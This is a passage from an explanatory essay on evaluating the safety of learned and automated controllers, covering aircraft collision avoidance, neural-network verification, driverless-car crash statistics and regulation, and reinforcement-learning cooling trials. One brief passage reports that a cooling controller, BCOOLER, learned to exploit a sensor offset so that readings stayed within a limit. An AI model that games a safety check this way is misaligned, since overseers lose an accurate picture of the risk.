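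The earlier European model did not adequately represent encounters like the one over Überlingen. The newer one represents traffic from 2015 and 2016, so it does not reflect any later changes in routes or aircraft. EUROCONTROL had too few recordings to model encounters among three or more aircraft, which account for less than 1% of alerts, so it relied on American simulations for those.

A comparison is less vulnerable to such errors than an absolute estimate. If the model makes every encounter too easy, both risk ratios will be too low, but the better system may still have the lower one. The comparison fails when an error favours one system. This is a particular concern with ACAS X because it could benefit from any mistake that its own model shares with the test model, as could an insulin controller trained and tested in one simulator.

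Stress tests provide some protection because they don't depend on how common an encounter is. In extreme cases modelled on Überlingen, ACAS Xa was more than three times as safe as TCAS II. EUROCONTROL also recommended monitoring ACAS Xa from its introduction. This was sensible because two recent faults in TCAS II equipment had taken more than a year to find and correct despite careful testing.

### Neural networks in place of the table

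ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can advise turns. That requires more information about the other aircraft's position and heading, and an early prototype's table took up about 2 gigabytes, too large for much of the hardware certified for aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's values, reducing storage to less than 3 megabytes. This step used machine learning, unlike the optimisation that had produced the table.

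A table gives answers only for the states it lists, so engineers can inspect every answer. A network also gives answers for all the states in between, and testing a finite number of them can't rule out a bad answer elsewhere. Katz and colleagues therefore developed a program, described in *Reluplex* (2017), that can prove a statement about every input in a range. For example, it can prove that a network will never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, within certain distances and speeds.

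Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are passing on their input, the network is just linear arithmetic, and a standard solver can check it. But with two cases per unit, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Reluplex solves the linear part first and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It could therefore handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, although *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases still limits such proofs.

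Katz and colleagues proved some of the properties they tested, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few. *DeepSafe* (2017) also used Reluplex, to look for regions around known examples where the network should always give the same answer.

These proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. A drone could receive advice that satisfies every property each second and still collide, because each manoeuvre changes the situation for the next decision. To rule that out, engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion of both aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer did so in 2019 for networks inspired by ACAS X. They proved some of the networks safe within set limits on how the aircraft moved, but looser limits allowed unsafe encounters. In 2022, Bak and Tran found collisions with the early ACAS Xu networks even when the sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice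 instantly and the intruder flew straight.

A proof for the whole encounter would avoid the main weakness of the risk ratio because it wouldn't depend on how often each encounter occurs, but it would still depend on the limits that engineers set for the aircraft and pilots. The collisions that Bak and Tran found aren't evidence against ACAS Xa, which uses a table on airliners, and they don't show that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the published standard for ACAS Xu specifies its algorithms in detail and follows hazard analysis, stress testing and safety validation.

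### Rules for learned components

Regulators could assess the ACAS Xa table much like other aircraft software. The standard specifies what the system must do, and manufacturers test their versions against it. EUROCONTROL wrote the logic in two programming languages, and both versions passed the required tests. A neural network is harder to assess this way. Certification normally requires developers to trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a network serves.

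The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn in operation. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. The roadmap doesn't itself provide a way to certify a neural network. The FAA expects to rely partly on industry standards, and SAE International and EUROCAE have been jointly drafting one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft standard covers the development of aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning, beginning with models trained before use.

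EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out how developers could show that a system is trustworthy, including how they manage training data, test the model and explain its output to users. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation.

The 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. It leaves reinforcement learning for later. A network that copies a collision-avoidance table and advises a pilot could therefore be covered, but one that learned to avoid aircraft by trial and error in a simulator would not.

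## Driverless cars and the miles needed for proof

ACAS X usually deals with one other aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend, but a driverless car shares the street with many people who watch it and react to what it does. The current policy is human driving, which isn't fixed and ranges from good to bad. Its main records are police reports of crashes. These leave out nearly all the decisions that didn't end in a crash, so an analyst can't reweight them to evaluate a new driving policy.

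The obvious alternative is to drive the car and count the crashes. This takes an enormous number of miles because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile.

### Miles without a death

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, and suppose that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with confidence 1 − δ that the true rate is below p, a fleet has to drive so far that a car with rate p would have had only a chance δ of a clean record. Setting e^(−pn) = δ gives

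n = −ln(δ) / p.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet needs three times the distance in which human drivers average one death. (The limit of one severe low per 19 person-years for Control-IQ came from the same rule, with 56 person-years divided by 3.)

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the formula to American roads. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

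A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet five times as safe has a 55% chance. After one death, the fleet must cover 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two deaths it must cover 578 million.

Proving that a car is better than human drivers by a particular amount takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the car's true rate, the distance is approximately

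n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. These are Kalra and Paddock's results:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

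Eleven billion miles would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock mention that a test for "no worse" would need fewer miles, but the formula still gives about 5 billion if the car is actually 20% safer and the regulator accepts a rate up to 10% above the human one.

RAND's 2016 report "Driving to Safety" concluded that test driving alone can't supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the public uses the cars. It recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. Software updates make the problem worse, because miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's.

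### A supervised test in Tempe

Testing on public roads also puts people at risk. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in November 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and could have stopped in about a third of that distance. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

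The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, so it began to slow the car with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that system switched on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

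The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also found that, before the test, Uber had no adequate procedure for assessing risks, did little to check on its test drivers, and had not dealt with the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plan before allowing tests. The Board asked the federal government to require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing on public roads.

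None of this evidence would have required millions of miles of driving. An engineer could have tested the one-second delay on a closed track with a dummy, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the driver looked away.

### Replaying old drives

Companies record what their cars' sensors detect and can use these recordings to test new software. The software chooses how to steer and brake, and a simulator moves the car accordingly. In the simplest version, everyone else on the road repeats exactly what they did in the recording.

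Testing new software against a recorded drive goes wrong as soon as the software does something that other people would have reacted to. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) with another car 40 metres behind at the same speed. In the recording, the old software kept going. The new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared because it has seen a child near the kerb. The recorded car behind doesn't slow down, so it runs into the simulated car after about 4.5 seconds. A real driver who reacted after 1.5 seconds and braked equally hard would have stopped 10 metres behind it.

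Replay can also hide a crash. Suppose the old software started a left turn early, and an oncoming driver slowed to let it through. The new software hesitates, then turns. In the replay the oncoming car still slows down, although the real driver would have had no reason to, so the turn looks safe.

Replay is therefore most reliable for checking whether the software recognises what is around it, and for the first second or two after the new version starts to drive differently from the old one. To test what happens after that, engineers need simulated road users who react. The result then depends on how well the engineers have modelled human behaviour, as it did with the encounter models for aircraft.

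*TeraSim* (2025) describes one such simulator, built to estimate crash rates by reproducing ordinary traffic. Its developers ran the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving program, through about 6,000 test episodes. The planner crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they gave for human drivers. Perception errors can't explain this, because the simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings. The planner may be bad, or the simulated traffic may be harder for it than real traffic, and the crash rate alone doesn't show which.

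### Rebuilding fatal crashes

Another approach is to test the software on past fatal crashes. In a 2021 study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, used evidence from fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, to reconstruct how the vehicles had moved. They then simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reported that the software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and in 82% of the 39 where it replaced the driver who had to respond. Of the seven crashes it failed to avoid, it made four less severe. In the other three, another car hit the Waymo from behind.

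By the zero-failure rule, 52 successes can only rule out a failure rate above about 6%. A larger problem is that the sample contains only crashes caused by human drivers' mistakes, often speeding or driving drunk, and Waymo's software does neither. The sample can't include crashes that the software would cause where a human driver would have had no trouble. The aircraft engineers had to count both the near collisions that the new system failed to prevent and those it caused, but reconstructed crashes provide data only on the first kind.

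Avoiding a crash that a drunk driver caused is also a low standard, so Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who always has their eyes on the conflict. In a 2022 study of reconstructed crashes, this model avoided 62.5% of those in which it had to respond to someone else's mistake, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. With so few crashes, the gap could easily be luck. The comparison also depends on when the researchers think an attentive person would have noticed the danger. If two estimates differ by half a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres between them. The model also only reacts to danger, whereas a careful driver may have already slowed down near a school.

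Waymo combines such results in a safety case, which lists the possible hazards, the criteria each software release must meet and the evidence that it meets them. A safety case can cover things that a crash rate can't, such as whether remote staff can help a stuck car. Its weakness is that the company chooses the hazards and criteria. Waymo says its safety case establishes an "absence of unreasonable risk" before release, and treats its crash record as a later check on whether the process worked.

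### The record after 271 million miles

That record is now long enough to test some of the claims. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in those areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

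| Crashes involving | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of traffic in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It counts every crash regardless of who was at fault.

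The largest reduction was at intersections, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. There were 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. Rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169. There were 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment instead of 13, a difference that could be chance.

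For injuries, then, Waymo has passed the test that Kalra and Paddock thought a fleet might never complete before public use. It passed largely because it built up miles while carrying the public, and because the improvement was much larger than 20%.

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over the 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a crash in San Francisco that killed one person and another in Arizona that killed a motorcyclist. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. Two deaths are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a twelfth of the national rate to almost two and a half times it.

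Leaving out the two deaths because Waymo wasn't at fault would be unfair unless we also left out deaths in which human drivers were blameless. But the national rate is too strict a benchmark for a single fleet. If one person dies in a crash between two cars, the national rate divides that death by the miles driven by all cars, while a driverless fleet's rate divides it by only that fleet's miles. A proper comparison would use the rate at which individual vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, which is higher.

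By Waymo's criteria, its three crashes with a serious injury or worse should include both deaths. The 95% reduction would then come almost entirely from injuries that people survived. Similar crashes cause serious injuries and deaths, so it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths as serious injuries become rarer, but these data don't yet show a drop in deaths.

Waymo may need a few more years to prove that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. A pedestrian died in August 2026 in a Dallas crash that also involved a Waymo. With three deaths, a fleet needs to drive 711 million miles to show a rate that low. Waymo reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would need about two more years without another death, even if the software stayed the same.

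### Disputes over the benchmark

Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes because people don't report every crash to the police. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. It doesn't adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

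The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, corrected for underreporting from the other direction. Its researchers removed from the driverless cars' records the crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported, as *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, they found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The two opposite corrections give nearly the same answer, which is good evidence that underreporting doesn't explain the result.

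The institute found a smaller reduction, 68%, for all police-reportable crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers. The researchers also had to judge whether a person would have reported each crash, and some of those judgments are debatable.

IIHS criticised the federal data more than it criticised Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. This method can show, for instance, that a company's cars have an unusual share of rear-end crashes, but it would miss a tenfold increase in every type of crash because the mix would stay the same.

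Critics also object to the comparison with all human drivers, who include drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with these drivers, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober. It has better evidence on the age of the cars. A study of insurance claims, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models.

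Driving conditions are harder to match between Waymo's cars and human drivers. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The five cities have little snow. These objections limit what the comparison can prove about a new city in winter, but they don't make it wrong for the places it covers. Waymo also pools data from every version of its software, so a recent update that made the cars worse could take months to show up in the results.

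### Three cars in a closed lane

Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company began offering rides in late 2025. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at Waymo had already calculated human crash rates on freeways for future comparisons, but Waymo says it has driven too few miles there to use them.

On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service, recalled all 3,871 of its cars for a software update, and began returning to freeways in July. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

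California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, calling its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no collision occurred. Because that is true, a crash rate would not have revealed the problem. There are few construction workers, so a car could drive into many closed lanes before it hit anyone. The software update also shows why a developer's own test isn't always enough, since Waymo presumably thought the update worked.

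The order shifts the burden of proof to Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company cannot run cars without a driver on California's freeways until it provides sufficient evidence that they can operate there safely. The cars can still carry passengers on surface streets, and Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

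### Permission to drive without a driver

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages. A company first tests its cars with a trained driver inside, then without one, and then applies to deploy them to the public. It needs separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Before deployment, the DMV has required the company to certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. New rules that the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, let it restrict part of a company's operations, as it did with freeways, and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations.

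Drafts of those rules also proposed at least 50,000 miles of testing before an ordinary car could advance to the next stage. By the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without a death would only rule out a death rate more than about 5,500 times that of human drivers. Such a test can catch a car that keeps running red lights, much as the first hundred patients in a trial can reveal a disastrous treatment.

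The US government doesn't license driverless cars. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and demand recalls. A company whose vehicle lacks required equipment, such as a steering wheel, needs an exemption. One possible ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, but this concerns the vehicle's design and doesn't require a comparison with human drivers.

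Federal policy in 2026 has mostly aimed to remove obstacles to driverless cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes another, from October 23, to drop some requirements for manual controls and set standards for optional lamps that identify driverless cars. The government has also been working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess their driving, with repeatable tests of particular skills to follow.

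Britain has the most demanding standard in law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes careless and incompetent drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the cars. The government planned to begin small passenger pilots in 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

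Many countries, though not the US, approve new vehicle models under United Nations standards. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways by themselves. It uses a simple model of a competent driver, with a reaction delay of 0.75 seconds and a fixed braking force, to decide which crashes the car should be able to avoid when another vehicle cuts in. In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general, which are due for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch.

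| Authority | Before supervised tests | Before driverless service | Comparison with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Permit and trained test driver | Permits for driverless tests and then for deployment | None required |
| US government | No driving test or licence | Equipment standards or an exemption | None required |
| Britain | Code of practice and a safety driver or operator | Authorisation under the 2024 Act, once in force | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver |
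| United Nations | Left to each country | Approval of the vehicle model | Competent-driver model in Regulation 157 |

None of these authorities requires a company to prove statistically, before launch, that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, no company could meet such a requirement. Britain comes closest, but a developer there will have to rely mainly on simulation, scenario tests and a safety case to show that it meets the standard.

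### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, argued that more people will die if regulators wait for nearly perfect cars. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures, the early start saved more lives over the first 15 years. Over 30 years, waiting never saved clearly more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Starting early helps because the cars replace human drivers sooner and keep improving after launch.

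The argument for allowing driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers is strong if we know that they are 10% safer. Demonstrating that would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator who allowed cars that only seemed 10% safer might be allowing cars that were 10% more dangerous. Kalra and Groves also assume that the public will tolerate deaths from a car that is only slightly better than a human driver, but a single bad crash can lead a city or state to ban the whole fleet.

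Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, accepted that wide deployment would be the true test, and warned that overly strict standards could prevent it from ever happening. If driverless cars drove a tenth of the 3 trillion miles that Americans cover each year, they would complete 51 billion miles in about two months. If they were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, about 56 more people would die than if humans had driven the same miles. That is fewer than the 77 extra deaths in the invented hospital trial, but pedestrians and other drivers would not have agreed to take part.

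Reaching a tenth of all miles would take several million cars at Waymo's present mileage per car, so a regulator could learn from smaller fleets for years first. Waymo's results suggest that the hardest case, a car only slightly better than a human, need not be the usual one. If injury crashes fall by 80% over hundreds of millions of miles, waiting for proof that deaths also fall would probably lead to more deaths. But that reasoning applies only to the kinds of road where Waymo collected those miles, and it didn't have that many on freeways.

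## Cooling control tried live within fixed limits

Engineers have let learned policies run real cooling plants without first proving the policies better than the controllers they replaced. They did so because when a building's cooling goes wrong, the rooms usually warm up over many minutes, and an engineer can switch the old controls back on. A driverless car can kill somebody before anyone has time to take over.

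*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such trials in detail. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. The trial sites were a university plant that cools several campus buildings and a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

### Twelve settings every five minutes

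Both plants pump chilled water around the buildings. Machines called chillers cool this water much as a refrigerator would and pass its heat to a second loop of water. Cooling towers outside cool the second loop by evaporation. If the towers run harder, they use more electricity but the chillers use less.

The current policy was a set of hand-written rules for this equipment. The candidate, called BCOOLER, read 50 measurements every five minutes, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then chose 12 settings, and its reward was the energy used over those five minutes, counted as a negative number. These were the settings at one site:

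| Setting | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature for each of three chillers | 40–52°F (4–11°C) |
| Number of chillers running | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40–100°F (4–38°C) |
| Flow in the second loop | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Number of pumps in each of the two loops | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
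| In cold weather, number of chillers used for cooling without their compressors | 0–3 |
| Water temperature in that mode | 42–52°F (6–11°C) |

BCOOLER had to obey 59 limits on its settings and 24 on later sensor readings. One sensor limit required the water supplied to the building to stay at or below 45°F (7°C). The program could always obey the limits on its settings, but sensor readings also depend on the weather and the people in the building, so it had to predict them.

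### Records in which nothing varied

The team had less than a year of records from the old rules and no accurate simulator. Because the rules were fixed, the records didn't cover most of what BCOOLER might do, just as the bank's records didn't cover applicants below its cutoff. If the rules always set the target temperature for the towers' water at 75°F, a model could predict the plant's power use from the weather and the demand for cooling without learning anything about power use at 70°F.

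The early models predicted the recorded energy use well, but their predictions hardly changed when the team changed the settings. Low error on the recorded data was therefore no evidence that a model could choose good settings.

The team replaced that measure with tests based on engineering knowledge. For instance, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a low cooling load, but less at a high load. The engineers worked out the size of a few dozen such effects from the records and their own expertise. They changed one setting at a time in the model's input and compared the effect it predicted with the one they expected. The average error across these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

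This is weaker evidence than off-policy evaluation aims for. It can show that a model has the physics roughly right, but it doesn't estimate how much energy the policy will use. Another ten years of records under the same rules wouldn't have helped, because the same settings would have remained untried. The team eventually trained BCOOLER only on data from the parts of the trial when it was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. BCOOLER also used 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, to try promising settings whose effects were uncertain.

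*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor. It started with little prior knowledge and learned the task after a few hours of exploration on the live system.

### How the plant could refuse a setting

At each step, BCOOLER chose from up to 100,000 generated combinations of settings, all of which satisfied the 59 limits on actions. The building's own control system then checked the choice again and could alter it before it reached the equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the same double check in Google's data centres. This check protects the plant from a software fault in the learned controller, but not from a danger that neither set of limits covers.

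BCOOLER also removed settings that it could not confidently call safe. It used ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A setting survived only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict an average of 44.6°F. The program keeps the setting if the standard deviation is 0.3°F, for a total of 44.9°F, but discards it if the standard deviation is 0.6°F, for a total of 45.2°F. This check can fail because ten networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

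If a sensor reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no setting passed the checks, control returned automatically to the old rules. Google's system made this switch gradually, since a sudden change of settings could itself cause problems. This fallback starts only after something has gone wrong, so it works only if the plant can tolerate the fault until the old rules correct it.

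An operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could take control. Either Trane or the DeepMind team could turn it off if they disliked its recommendations, but only Trane could turn it back on. A plant operator usually has much longer to notice a danger than the test driver in Tempe, who had seconds.

These safeguards depend on good limits, and the building managers had never had to write theirs down so exactly. Some limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted setting. Others prohibited things that the old rules did routinely, so the team and Trane relaxed them. Limits that are too strict waste only some energy. A missing limit is more dangerous, and it can go unnoticed for years under fixed rules that never come near the danger.

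A limit also works only if its sensor is accurate. Luo and colleagues found that one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F, which saved energy and stayed within the limit. But if the main sensor had been wrong instead, the water would have been too warm, and no safeguard that relied on that sensor would have reacted.

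### Alternate days for three months

Each trial lasted about three months, with BCOOLER and the old rules controlling the plant on alternate days. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each change, when the previous controller's settings could still affect the plant. It grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

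Luo and colleagues report energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, but give no margin of error. If a day's energy use still varied by 15% after this matching, the difference between controllers would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points with 45 days on each. A saving of 9% would then be hard to explain by chance. A three-month trial can be long enough to show this because a meter measures energy use every day.

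Averaging the percentage savings over time could make them look larger than they were, because BCOOLER saved a larger share of energy in cool weather and at low loads. For example, if it cut power from 300 to 255 kilowatts in 60% of hours and from 800 to 768 in the rest, the savings would be 15% and 4%. These average 10.6% by time, but total energy use would fall by only 8%. The published figures would have this problem only if the team averaged percentages rather than kilowatts.

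BCOOLER kept sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some of the limits were too tight for either controller to meet. The trials therefore support the claim that BCOOLER was no worse than the old rules on comfort, but not that it always stayed within its limits.

The trials also didn't test a single fixed policy, because BCOOLER retrained every day and the team fixed software faults along the way. The savings grew during the trial, perhaps because of the extra data, the fixes or the cooler autumn weather. Neither trial covered a full year. But Trane had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

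### From advice to direct control at Google

Google handed control of its data-centre cooling to a learned system in stages. From 2016, the system recommended settings and operators decided whether to use them. This saved around 40% of the cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). By August 2018, the system was setting the equipment directly in several data centres. By then, operators had seen many of its recommendations, a kind of evidence that BCOOLER's first site didn't have.

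Google restricted direct control to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. But they compared the system with the plants' performance before AI control, not with the old rules running over the same period. Changes in weather, equipment or load could therefore explain part of the gain. The alternate-day comparison at Luo's sites provides better evidence, even though the savings there were smaller.

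### Live trials since 2025

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on past records and ran it in a commercial data centre, where it set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the server room. The records covered only a narrow range of settings, so the researchers built physical knowledge into the model to help it predict outside that range. They report savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits over 2,000 hours of experiments. By the zero-failure rule, this rules out a rate above about one violation every four weeks. Because violations are unacceptable at production sites, the researchers compared their method with others on a separate testbed of 22 servers.

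A less successful trial is at least as informative. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Its developers had trained it in a simulator calibrated on the real plant, and it did better than the old rules there:

| | Old rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Old rules, live | Learned, live |
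|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilowatt-hour (cents) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The simulations covered 90 days, while the live tests covered three and started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost could be luck. The much larger temperature shortfall, which the simulations had not shown, is harder to dismiss. During production, the old rules took over whenever the storage tank left the range of 45–85°C, so the simulator's misleading result led to only a few days of water that was too cool.

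Simulation can also underestimate a learned controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller by Silvestri and colleagues that used 29% more energy in simulation than an ideal predictive controller. Over a two-month cooling season in a real building, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Such trials are still rare. The same review cites a survey in which only 11% of studies of learned building control had reached a real building, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that evidence from deployment lags behind algorithm development.

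*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a more cautious route for data centres. Operators would develop the policy and its limits in simulation, run the policy on live data without acting on its outputs, and then give it supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant.

### Changing one condition at a time

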